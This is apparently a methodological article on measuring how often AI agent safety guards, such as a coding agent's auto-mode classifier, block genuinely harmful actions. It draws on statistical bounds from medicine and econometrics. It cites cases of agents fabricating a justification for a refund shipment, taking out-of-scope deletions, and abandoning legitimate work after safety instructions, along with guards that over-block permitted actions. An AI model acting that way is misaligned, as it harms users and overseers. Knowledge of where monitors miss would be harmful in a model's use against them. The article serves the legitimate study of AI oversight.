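| Blocked calls | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
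|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 32 | 52 |
| Authorized, and passed later in the conversation | 0 | 175 |
| Authorized, but never approved | 0 | 147 |
| Total in ordinary conversations | 32 | 374 |

All of Tool-Guard's blocks stopped unauthorized calls, compared with 14% of Policy-Guard's. But Policy-Guard held the 175 calls in the second row only until the agent had completed a step such as asking the customer to confirm. If skipping that step counts as a violation, 61% of Policy-Guard's blocks were justified. Policy-Guard never approved the other 147 calls that it blocked by mistake, and 100 of the 101 conversations containing those calls failed.

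These labels leave out the attack conversations, where a block is more likely to be right. The published block rates imply about 77 unlabelled blocks there for Tool-Guard and 251 for Policy-Guard. Applied to all blocks, the worst-case bounds put the share that stopped an unauthorized call between 29% and 100% for Tool-Guard and between 8% and just under 50% for Policy-Guard.

Expert reviewers can consider circumstances that no list covers. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) had three people judge the effect of safety instructions derived from a coding agent's past failures. The agent attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the instructions and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. The reviewers credited the instructions with preventing an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 guided runs. They found no effect in 139 runs and an adverse effect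 in 32, mostly because the agent abandoned legitimate work.

The reviewers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This does not establish that their labels were accurate, because they could see which runs had the instructions and may have shared the same expectations. The 129 successes also don't measure block precision, because AgentGuard only instructs the agent and never intercepts an action, and each label describes a whole run rather than a single action.

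Comparisons between separate runs are also weak because the runs can differ by chance. Sankar and colleagues found 43 tasks that one model solved when LeanGuard gave no reasons for its blocks but failed when it gave reasons. In 35 of the failed runs, LeanGuard had not blocked anything. If an action occurs in another run but not in the guarded one, a reviewer may therefore credit the guard with a difference that arose by chance.

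### Correcting for wrong labels

Operators with thousands of blocked actions to label will want to use a language model, and some of its labels will be wrong. Sankar and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find policy violations among calls that LeanGuard had allowed. In the runs where LeanGuard explained its blocks, the judge flagged 97 calls. For 22 of them, LeanGuard had relied on facts that weren't available to the judge, such as whether a customer was abroad when the agent switched on roaming. For another 38, which concerned consent, the judge's label conflicted with LeanGuard's record of a confirmation. An audit found that some of those records were wrong, so not all of these conflicts were the judge's errors.

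A judge can also miss harm. In one of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' attack conversations, an agent shipped a replacement sofa and entered "technician total-loss determination" as the reason, although no technician had visited. A judge with access only to the order record would find the replacement justified.

Two numbers describe these errors. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful blocks that it labels harmful, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless blocks that it labels harmless. The share of all blocks that it labels harmful, q, combines the harmful blocks that it catches with the harmless ones that it mislabels:

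q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for precision gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, which means the judge does better than chance. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a model judges all 1,000 blocks in the invented log and labels 600 harmful, so q is 60%. The evaluator is confident that the model's sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1 and its specificity is between 0.7 and 1. The safeguard's precision then lies between 43% and 75%.

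| Sensitivity | Specificity | Block precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% |

The most extreme estimates occur when the judge makes only one kind of mistake. In the last row, it misses 120 of the 600 harmful blocked actions and wrongly flags 120 of the 400 harmless ones, so the errors cancel. An imbalance between the two kinds of error distorts the estimate, so a single accuracy figure for the judge is of little use.

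If the judge had labelled only a random sample of 400 blocks, sampling error would widen the interval to about 38% to 80%. The formula enlarges this error because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is less than 1 unless the judge is perfect. The share of blocks labelled harmful can also rule out some error rates. If the judge had labelled only 20% of the blocks harmful, a specificity of 0.7 would give a negative precision, so the true specificity would have to be at least 0.8.

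The limits on the judge's sensitivity and specificity are hard to justify. An evaluator could measure both on executed actions, whose outcomes are known, but blocked actions are harder to judge. The harmless ones looked dangerous enough for the guard to stop, so a judge built on a similar model may well misclassify them too. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout, but its specificity is 0.95 on executed actions and only 0.7 on blocked ones. If the guard's true precision is 50%, an evaluator using the figures from executed actions would estimate it at 65%.

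Econometricians who study misclassified survey answers often assume only a limit on the total share of wrong answers. If at most 10% of the judge's labels are wrong, in whatever combination, precision is between 50% and 70%. The same limit can apply to the 400 blocks that staff chose to review. Up to 40 of those labels might be wrong, so the range widens from 24%–84% to 20%–88%.

Checking some of the judge's labels by hand avoids the need to know sensitivity and specificity at all. Suppose experts settle 50 blocks drawn at random from the 600 that the judge labelled harmful, and 50 from the 400 that it labelled harmless. If they confirm 45 of the first group and find that 5 of the second were in fact harmful, then

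p = 0.6 × 45/50 + 0.4 × 5/50 = 58%

The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 9 for a plain random sample of 100 blocks. The judge's labels therefore improve the estimate, even though nobody has to assume they are correct. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used this kind of sample, with 50 positive and 50 negative verdicts, to check a model that compares pieces of text. They found 91% agreement with human annotators.

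The draw within each group has to be random. Asif and colleagues send a case to human reviewers when the judge's confidence is low. This is a sensible way to correct individual labels, but the judge is most likely to be wrong in those cases, so its error rate there would be a poor estimate of its error rate on other labels. The calculation also treats the experts' answers as correct, so if they disagree about what the branch deletion would have destroyed, that block should be counted as unsettled.

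## Bounding precision from the total rate of harmful attempts

An evaluator can also find block precision without examining any blocked action. Every harmful action that agents attempt either runs or is blocked, so the evaluator can take the number of harmful attempts from an outside source and subtract the number of those that ran to get the number the guard blocked.

Suppose the agents in the invented log attempted 800 harmful actions. The log shows that 198 of them ran, so the guard blocked the other 602 and its precision was 60.2%. In symbols, let r be the residual harm rate, meaning harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. It equals (1 − b)e, which is 0.198% here. Rearranging the law of total probability gives

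p = (h − r) / b

The log gives r and b, so only the total harm rate, h, is unknown. But dividing by the block rate magnifies any error in h. This guard blocks 1% of actions, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in h becomes an error of 10 points in precision. For a guard that blocks 0.1% of actions, the same error in h would become an error of 100 points, too large for the evaluator to learn anything about precision.

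One can estimate the total rate of harmful attempts from error rates measured on test sets, or from an experiment that runs some sessions under a looser guard.

### Precision from published error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode's error rates on three sets of actions. The intervals below are approximate and treat the actions as independent.

| Test set | Actions | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
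| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false positives | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Let f be the false positive rate and m the miss rate. The guard correctly blocks a share h(1 − m) of all proposed actions and wrongly blocks a share (1 − h)f, so

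p = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

With f at 0.4% and m at 17%, precision depends on how often agents attempt something harmful. The counts are per 100,000 proposed actions.

| Harmful share of attempts | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1% | 830 | 396 | 68% |

Almost all actions are harmless in every row, so the number of mistaken blocks hardly changes, while the number of correct blocks grows a hundredfold. Precision reaches 50% when about 0.48% of attempts are harmful.

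The small sample of 52 has little effect on the precision estimate. If 0.1% of attempts are harmful, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers precision only from 19% to 15%, while raising the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.5% lowers it from 22% to 14%. The total harm rate matters far more, and none of the three test sets measures it. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) gives bounds for the equivalent medical case, in which a clinician knows a test's error rates and the patient's prior risk only as ranges. Precision rises with the harm rate and falls with the miss and false positive rates, so it is lowest when all three are at their least favourable values and highest when all three are at their most favourable. With the ranges above, precision could be from 1% to 75%.

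Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 employee calls were benign. If it assumed they all were, then 0.4% is the block rate on that traffic, including any correct blocks. The false positive rate would then be lower than 0.4%, and the formula would understate precision. In that case, at most about 0.48% of the calls can have been harmful, since a guard that catches 83% of harmful attempts would otherwise have blocked more than 0.4% of the calls.

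The 17% miss rate is more likely too low than too high. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's fast filter on this set and cites results on it as a reason for hiding the agent's prose from the classifier.

### Fitting the error rates to a log

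An operator with a log doesn't have to guess the total harm rate, because the block rate contains information about it. If harmless actions account for 0.4 percentage points of a 1% block rate, harmful ones must account for the rest. The formula is

h = (b − f) / (1 − m − f)

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses this correction to recover the share of people infected from the share who test positive. The same correction adjusts for a judge's wrong labels, and here the guard takes the judge's place. In the invented log, the correction gives a total harm rate of 0.73% and a precision of 60%.

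The harmful actions that ran provide a second estimate of precision. If the guard misses 17% of harmful attempts and 198 got through, agents must have made about 1,165 harmful attempts, of which the guard blocked about 967. Precision would then be 97%. The two estimates are far apart, so auto mode's two published rates cannot both hold exactly in this log.

The two error rates can both hold approximately. A false positive rate between 0.3% and 0.5% puts precision between 50% and 70%. A miss rate of up to 30% puts precision at 46% or more but gives no useful upper bound, because the log rules out any miss rate below 16.5%. Precision between 50% and 70% satisfies both and implies that the guard misses 22% to 28% of harmful attempts.

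Most of that narrowing comes from the false positive rate, and precision is very sensitive to that rate once the block rate is known. If the guard wrongly blocked 0.8% of this operator's harmless actions instead of 0.4%, its precision would be 20%. The interval of 50% to 70% therefore depends on the assumption that the false positive rate Anthropic measured on its own employees' work also holds for this operator's.

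The infection paper applies its formula only to people who were tested and allows any infection rate among everyone else. The equivalent for auto mode is to apply the formula only to actions that the classifier reviews. The classifier's error rates don't cover edits that skip review, so estimating the harm from those edits requires an audit.

### Why error rates change with the workload

Medical researchers have long known that a test's error rates can differ between the clinic that developed it and the clinic that uses it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases are a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the line between sick and healthy. If researchers recruit very sick and very healthy people, few are near that line and the test looks excellent.

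Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. A study compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test is right for 97% of each group. At that accuracy, if 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, finds that the same test catches 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people. With those figures and the same 10% infection rate, a positive result would be correct only half the time.

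For a guard, the borderline actions are mostly those where the user's consent is unclear. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. That mistake is unlikely in a synthetic test where the agent uploads passwords to an unknown website, which may explain why auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks but 17% of the real overreaching actions.

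In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on borderline cases. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches. Each request makes the goal clear but may not specify which items the agent is allowed to act on. The agent made 253 changes, 142 of them outside the scope the researchers had defined. Auto mode failed to block 81.0% of those 142 and blocked 19.8% of the other 111.

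Part of the miss rate comes from actions the classifier never saw. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file in its project directory, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those out of scope and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload, and warn against applying theirs to ordinary use. Their warning is consistent with the invented log, where the guard blocks 1% of all actions and so can't be blocking 19.8% of the harmless ones.

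In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. If we use "out of scope" as a proxy for "harmful", we can also calculate the precision of the blocks from the counts in both studies.

| Run | Miss rate | False positive rate | Out-of-scope share of actions | Block precision |
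|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 20% | 56% | 55% (27 of 49) |
| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% | 32% | 37% (11 of 30) |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 42% | 33% (6 of 18) |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 42% | 32% (7 of 22) |

A guard that blocked actions at random would have a precision close to the out-of-scope share, and none of these guards did much better. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the rates at which the checkers blocked permitted and forbidden actions. The April run reached a precision of 55% only because more than half of the actions were out of scope. On a workload where 0.1% of attempts are harmful, a guard with the same error rates would have a precision of about 0.1%.

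Their study also shows that error rates depend on how the request is worded. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the rule, such as that the agent could delete only the user's own files, and resubmitted the same recorded actions. The share of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. Operators should therefore expect error rates to vary with how carefully their staff write requests.

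The total harm rate changes too. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code's checker still blocked about 6% of permitted actions, so its precision in those runs was zero. A guard can therefore have low precision because the agents are behaving well and there is nothing harmful to block.

A checker's error rate can vary between runs even on the same actions. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

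### Tests that measure only recall

A test set that contains only dangerous actions gives only the miss rate. Anthropic's largest comparison of auto mode with human review used such a set. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through six that they had refused.

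This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more obvious dangers than a tired reviewer does. It is not evidence about precision, because a guard that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues saw nearly this happen when they replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with a stronger one. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

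An evaluator who knows the block rate can still use a recall figure to estimate precision, which equals h(1 − m) / b. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command, then about 0.5% of their refusals stop something dangerous. This estimate is rough because the testers were not working on their own code, and users refuse commands for many reasons besides danger.

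After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### A looser guard on randomly chosen sessions

The operator can avoid borrowed error rates by running an experiment. It picks some sessions at random and gives them a looser guard, which blocks fewer actions and so leaves fewer outcomes missing. Suppose the looser guard blocks 0.2% of proposed actions, and the operator finds that 0.7% of proposed actions ran and did harm. The worst-case bounds put the total harm rate in those sessions between 0.7% and 0.9%. Because the operator chose the sessions at random, the same range applies to sessions under the main guard, apart from sampling error. Therefore

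(0.7% − 0.198%) / 1% ≤ p ≤ (0.9% − 0.198%) / 1%

Precision is between 50% and 70%. This interval happens to match the one from auto mode's published rates, but does not depend on anyone else's test set.

The result is easiest to understand if the looser guard is the main guard with a higher threshold, so that it blocks a subset of the same actions. Of the main guard's 1,000 blocks, the looser guard would have let 800 run. Letting them run raised the number of harmful actions from 198 to 700, so 502 of the 800 were harmful, or 63%. Both guards would block the remaining 200, whose outcomes are unknown, so between 502 and 702 of the main guard's blocks were harmful.

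Econometricians call the random assignment an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects which outcomes the analyst sees but is otherwise unconnected to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out three conditions for cases such as bail, where courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. The conditions apply to guards as follows.

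- The guards block different shares of actions.
- Which guard a session gets is unrelated to how harmful its actions would be.
- The guard affects the recorded outcome only by letting the action run or blocking it.

With several guards, the total harm rate must lie in every guard's worst-case interval, as the chance of survival did in Manski's example of the three clinicians. If guard z has block rate b<sub>z</sub> and residual harm rate r<sub>z</sub>, then

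largest r<sub>z</sub> ≤ h ≤ smallest (r<sub>z</sub> + b<sub>z</sub>)

Rambachan and colleagues build on Manski's 1994 version of this idea to bound the performance of predictive algorithms. Chen and colleagues prove that the interval is as narrow as these conditions allow, for any number of decision-makers.

A guard's lower limit is below h by the share of actions that are harmful and blocked, so a lenient guard gives a good lower limit. Its upper limit is above h by the share that are harmless and blocked, so a guard that blocks few harmless actions gives a good upper limit, even if it blocks a lot overall. Suppose a third guard blocks 0.5% of actions and lets through harmful actions at a rate of 0.35%. Its interval for h is 0.35% to 0.85%, which lowers the upper limit on h from 0.9% to 0.85% and the upper limit on the main guard's precision from 70% to 65%.

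If the gap between two guards' intervals is too large to be explained by chance, one of the conditions has failed. One team may have searched harder for harm, or users may have switched guards. But when an evaluator estimates many intervals, the largest lower limit tends to be too high by chance, so confidence intervals for bounds that use it need a correction.

Splitting actions by kind can improve the bounds here, although it does not improve the worst-case bounds on precision in a single log. Suppose the looser guard concentrates on different actions from the main guard. The counts are per 100,000 proposed actions.

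| | Range from main guard | Range from looser guard | Range from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shell commands | 180 to 1,080 | 660 to 710 | 660 to 710 |
| Other harmful actions | 18 to 118 | 40 to 190 | 40 to 118 |
| All harmful actions | 198 to 1,198 | 700 to 900 | 700 to 828 |

The looser guard gives the lower ceiling for shell commands, and the main guard gives the lower ceiling for everything else. Using the lower ceiling for each kind of action reduces the overall ceiling on precision from 70% to 63%.

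### Exact answers and what they assume

Chen and colleagues also give a formula that yields a single value for the total rate. With two guards, it divides the difference in their residual harm rates by the difference in the shares of actions they let run. It is valid only if the unrecorded factors that make an action harmful are unrelated to how differently the guards treat it. Chen and colleagues describe this assumption as often implausible in practice, and it is false for guards, whose purpose is to treat harmful actions differently from harmless ones. In the example, the formula gives 0.502% / 0.8%, or 63%, as the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, but the bounds put that share below 1%. The 63% is instead the precision of the 800 blocks on which the guards disagree.

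Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) take a different approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. To compare how judges treat Black and white defendants of equal risk, they need each group's average risk of misconduct before trial, including the risk of defendants whom judges detained. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. If courts assigned defendants to that judge at random, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the average risk. New York City had no such judge, so the researchers extrapolated from how misconduct rates varied among the most lenient real ones.

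The same extrapolation for guards would draw a straight line through the two observed points. The residual harm rate is 0.198% at a block rate of 1% and 0.7% at a block rate of 0.2%, so the line reaches about 0.83% at a block rate of zero, which would put the main guard's precision at 63%. If the looser guard's blocks are a subset of the main guard's, the straight line assumes that the 200 actions both guards block are harmful as often as the 800 that only the main guard blocks. The 200 are probably harmful more often, since even the looser guard blocks them, so the true precision is likely above 63%.

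Unlike New York's courts, an operator can create the supremely lenient judge. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) points out that a randomized experiment can supply the missing average. For a guard, this would be a log-only arm, a randomly chosen group of sessions in which the guard records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Every outcome in that arm is observed, so the observed harm rate is the total harm rate.

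### Sampling error in a log-only arm

A log-only arm replaces the bounds on precision with a single estimate, but the sampling error is large because harmful actions are rare and dividing by a small block rate magnifies the error. Suppose 80 of the arm's 10,000 actions do harm, a rate of 0.8% with a 95% margin of about 0.17 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.2% of actions that are harmful but not blocked, then dividing by the 1% block rate, gives a precision of 60%, plus or minus about 17 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 120,000 actions. Determining whether each of 100 randomly chosen blocked actions was harmful gives a margin of 9 points.

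The real margin would be wider, because the operator assigns whole sessions and the actions within a session are rarely independent.

The operator can get a better estimate from the same data by using the guard's recorded verdicts. The main guard would have blocked about 100 of 10,000 actions, and in this arm all of those ran. The share of them that did harm is a direct estimate of precision, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require the subtraction or the residual harm rate.

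An incomplete audit biases either calculation. If the operator finds only four in five of the harmful actions, it underestimates both the total and residual harm rates by a fifth. The calculated precision is then also a fifth too low, at 48% instead of 60%.

Blocking an agent changes what it tries next, whereas a judge's decision about one defendant doesn't change who comes before the court next. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the agent retried blocked restart commands one at a time, which raised both the number of actions and the number of mistaken blocks. The attempts, and therefore the total harm rate, may differ between sessions under a strict guard and sessions under a loose one. The operator can avoid this by running both guards' checks on every action and counting each session only up to the first action that either would block. The resulting precision describes first blocks and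 leaves out retries.

### Letting harmful actions run safely

The greatest obstacle to a log-only arm is the harm it allows. In the example, about 80 harmful actions would run, compared with about 20 if the main guard screened the same number of actions. The larger arm of 120,000 actions would let through more than 700 extra harmful ones. Few operators would accept that on live systems, so the arm needs tools whose effects are simulated or reversible.

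*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox, reports what the command changed, and undoes the changes if the approver blocks it. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The program also replaced a source file with a comment, which nobody could have known from the command. Auto mode allowed the command, but the sandbox's report showed the damage. An operator could use the same mechanism to record the effects of every action in a log-only arm and discard the harmful effects.

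A sandbox cannot undo an email or a payment, and nearly half of POLAR's blocks were on actions like these. The operator could connect the agent to a fake mail server or bank, but would then have to judge what the real recipient would have done. Alternatively, the operator could leave such actions under the main guard and run the log-only arm on the rest. The experiment would then measure the precision of blocks on reversible actions, but the precision of the other blocks could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

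## Limiting how much blocked and executed actions can differ

An operator that cannot let suspicious actions run, even in a sandbox, has to reason about them from the actions that did run. In the invented log, block precision is somewhere between 0 and 100% if blocked actions can differ from executed ones without limit, and 0.2% if the two groups do not differ at all. A sensitivity model covers the cases between these extremes. The evaluator chooses a sensitivity parameter, which limits how much the groups can differ, and gets an interval for precision that widens as the parameter increases.

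### Where the differences come from

The log records some of the differences between blocked and executed actions. For example, deletions are riskier than reads and guards block them more often, so an analyst would compare blocked deletions with executed deletions. The difference that remains after such comparisons comes from unmeasured confounding, and the sensitivity parameter limits how large that difference can be.

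A human approver knows things that nobody wrote down. A developer who refuses to delete a branch may know from a conversation that a colleague still needs it, but the log contains only the command and the refusal. The Harvard researchers Dobbie and Yang describe the hope that people overseeing algorithms will add "valuable private information" and correct bad predictions. Using this information improves an approver's decisions but makes the log harder to analyze.

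With an automated guard, confounding appears when the analyst reduces the transcript the guard read to a few features, such as the tool and the type of command. These features leave out the vague request behind the blocked branch deletion, so the deletion looks the same as one the user had clearly asked for.

Recording more features reduces this problem but leaves fewer executed actions to compare with each blocked one. Eventually there are none, because a guard that always makes the same decision on the same transcript never allows an action identical to one it blocked.

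### Three ways to state the limit

Suppose for now that the analyst treats the whole log as one kind of action. The executed harm rate, e, is 0.2%, and the analyst wants an upper bound on block precision, p.

The most direct model limits the outcome ratio. It assumes that blocked actions are at most G times as likely to be harmful as executed ones, so

p ≤ G × e

If G is 1, blocked actions are no more harmful than executed ones. If G is 500, the ceiling is 100%, so the assumption no longer rules anything out.

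The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits the guard's decisions instead. It uses the odds of execution, meaning the number of actions that ran divided by the number blocked. These odds are 99 for the whole log. The model assumes that the odds for harmful actions and the odds for harmless actions each differ from the overall odds by a factor of at most L.

Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on harm. Among harmful actions, the odds of execution are (1 − b)e / bp, where b is the block rate. Dividing by the overall odds, (1 − b) / b, leaves e / p, which must be at least 1 / L. The same steps for harmless actions leave (1 − e) / (1 − p), which must be at most L. Precision therefore has two ceilings, and the lower one applies:

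p ≤ L × e  and  p ≤ 1 − (1 − e) / L

The second ceiling matters only where harm is common. In the invented log, it is lower than the first only if L is above 499, and by then both ceilings allow a precision of at least 99.8%. But if half of the executed actions of some kind were harmful, an L of 2 would cap precision at 75%, while the first formula alone would allow 100%.

Paul Rosenbaum's model, which statisticians developed for studies without random assignment, compares harmful and harmless actions with each other instead of with the average action. It assumes that their odds of execution differ by a factor of at most R. Dividing one of the ratios above by the other shows that the odds of harm among blocked actions are then at most R times the odds among executed ones, which gives

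p ≤ Re / (1 − e + Re)

With a parameter of 300, the upper bound on precision is 60% under the first two models and 38% under Rosenbaum's. A guard whose true precision is 60% best illustrates why.

| | Ran | Blocked | Odds of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 198 | 600 | 0.33 |
| Harmless | 98,802 | 400 | 247 |
| All actions | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99 |

This guard's precision is 300 times its executed harm rate, so G must be at least 300. The odds for harmful actions are 1/300 of the overall odds, so L must also be at least 300. But the odds for harmless actions are about 750 times the odds for harmful ones, so R must be about 750. An evaluator who finds a parameter in another study therefore has to check which model it belongs to.

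Rambachan and colleagues prove that if either model about decisions holds with a given number, the same number limits the outcome ratio. For Rosenbaum's model at 300, this limit gives a ceiling of 60%, which is valid but looser than the exact formula's 38%.

All three models also need a floor on how harmful blocked actions are relative to executed ones. Tan's and Rosenbaum's models limit the difference in both directions, but a parameter of 300 still allows a guard that mostly blocks harmless actions, so the lower bound on precision is close to zero. Evaluators often add the assumption that blocked actions are at least as harmful as executed ones, but this can fail. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark of ambiguous requests, 55% of the actions that auto mode blocked were out of scope, compared with 56% of those it let run.

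### Limits on outcomes or limits on decisions

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit how much outcomes can differ, because it is hard to say how unrecorded information influenced the past decisions of judges or doctors. Sometimes several people shape one decision. For example, a loan goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, and an analyst may understand the bank's choice much better than the applicant's.

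For an automated guard, the opposite preference can make sense. The operator can rerun the guard and measure its error rates, which determine Rosenbaum's R. The odds of execution are (1 − f) / f for harmless actions and m / (1 − m) for harmful ones, where f is the false positive rate and m is the miss rate. Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode, which make R about 1,200. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, the rates were 19.8% and 81%, which make R about 0.95. Both sets of rates describe the same product, so R depends on the workload as much as on the guard.

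Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed a way to compare decision rules that works with Tan's model, Rosenbaum's model or an instrumental variable. Each supplies limits on the unknown quantities, and the rest of the calculation is the same whichever one the evaluator chooses.

### Why values from lending are too small

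In their study of bank loans, Rambachan and colleagues let the outcome ratio go up to 2 or 3. These values are reasonable for loans, but in the invented log they would cap precision at 0.4% and 0.6%, so even with a ratio of 3, at most six of the 1,000 blocks would have prevented harm. The other two models give almost the same ceilings, because they differ noticeably from the outcome ratio only when harm is more common.

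A guard that blocked six harmful actions would stop 3% of harmful attempts, while one that blocked 1% of actions at random would stop 1%. An evaluator who borrows a ratio of 3 therefore assumes that the guard is nearly useless, and would report very low precision however well the guard worked.

The bank and the guard select cases differently. The bank funded about a third of its applications, and the unfunded applicants included people who turned down its offer, perhaps because they had a better one elsewhere. Both groups were large and had much in common. A guard, by contrast, picks out one action in a hundred because it looks dangerous.

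A guard that is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones raises the harm rate among blocked actions and lowers it among executed ones, and both effects increase the outcome ratio. Suppose the guard with 600 harmful blocks now catches 99 of the 198 harmful actions it used to miss, while still blocking 1,000 actions. Its precision rises from 60% to about 70%, but its outcome ratio rises from 300 to 699.

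A single ratio for the whole log therefore has to be very large, and few people could judge whether 250 or 350 is more plausible. The evaluator needs to compare actions that are more alike.

### Splitting the log by kind

Suppose the evaluator separates out destructive commands, such as deletions and forced overwrites.

| | Proposed | Blocked | Ran | Ran and did harm | Executed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
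| Destructive commands | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 200 | 97,800 | 78 | 0.08% |

Now suppose that, within each kind of action, blocked actions are between one and five times as likely to be harmful as executed ones. Then between 10% and 50% of the blocked destructive commands, or 80 to 400, would have been harmful. The other 200 blocks contain less than one harmful action on average, even at the upper limit. Precision is therefore between 8% and 40%, recall is between 29% and 67%, and the total harm rate is between 0.28% and 0.60%.

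Without the split, the same limits of 1 and 5 would put precision between 0.2% and 1%. The split raises these bounds so much because 80% of blocks are destructive commands, compared with about 1% of executed actions. This difference alone makes blocked actions about 40 times as likely to be harmful as executed ones, so the parameter only has to cover the remaining difference within each kind of action. For precision to reach 60%, the parameter must be 300 in the undivided log but only about 7.5 within each kind.

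Splitting the log did not improve the worst-case bounds on precision, but it helps here because the outcome ratio connects the blocked actions of each kind to the executed actions of the same kind. The result therefore also depends on which features the analyst uses to split the log. If blocked and executed actions of the same kind are equally harmful, precision is 0.2% with no split, 0.4% when the analyst separates shell commands from other actions, and 8% when the analyst separates destructive commands. Anyone who reports a sensitivity parameter therefore has to report the features too.

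The choice of model matters more after the split, because harm is common among destructive commands. The ceilings on precision are as follows.

| Parameter within each kind | Outcome ratio | Marginal sensitivity model | Rosenbaum's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 73% | 42% |
| 20 | 80% | 77% | 55% |

The precision bound based on the outcome ratio stops at about 80% when the ratio is 10 or more, because all 800 blocked destructive commands may then be harmful while almost none of the other blocked actions are.

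### The weak point of the 8% to 40% interval

The limit of 5 is easier to defend for destructive commands than for other actions. The guard blocked only 200 of the 98,000 other actions, so those 200 were presumably unusual in some way. Yet a ratio of 5 implies that practically none of those blocks prevented harm. For half of them to have prevented harm, the ratio would have to be about 630. The undivided log has the same problem on a larger scale.

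An evaluator can apply the limit to only the kinds of action for which it is credible. If the ratio is between 1 and 5 for destructive commands and nothing is assumed about the other 200 blocks, precision is between 8% and 60%. The evaluator can also divide those 200 further, such as by separating uploads to unknown websites from the rest, as long as some actions of each kind ran.

Nearly all of the interval also comes from a small part of the log, the 120 harmful actions among 1,200 executed destructive commands. If the actions were independent draws, the 95% margin of error on the 10% harm rate would be 1.7 percentage points, and multiplying by 5 enlarges that error at the upper end. Including sampling error widens the interval from 8% to 40% to roughly 7% to 47%.

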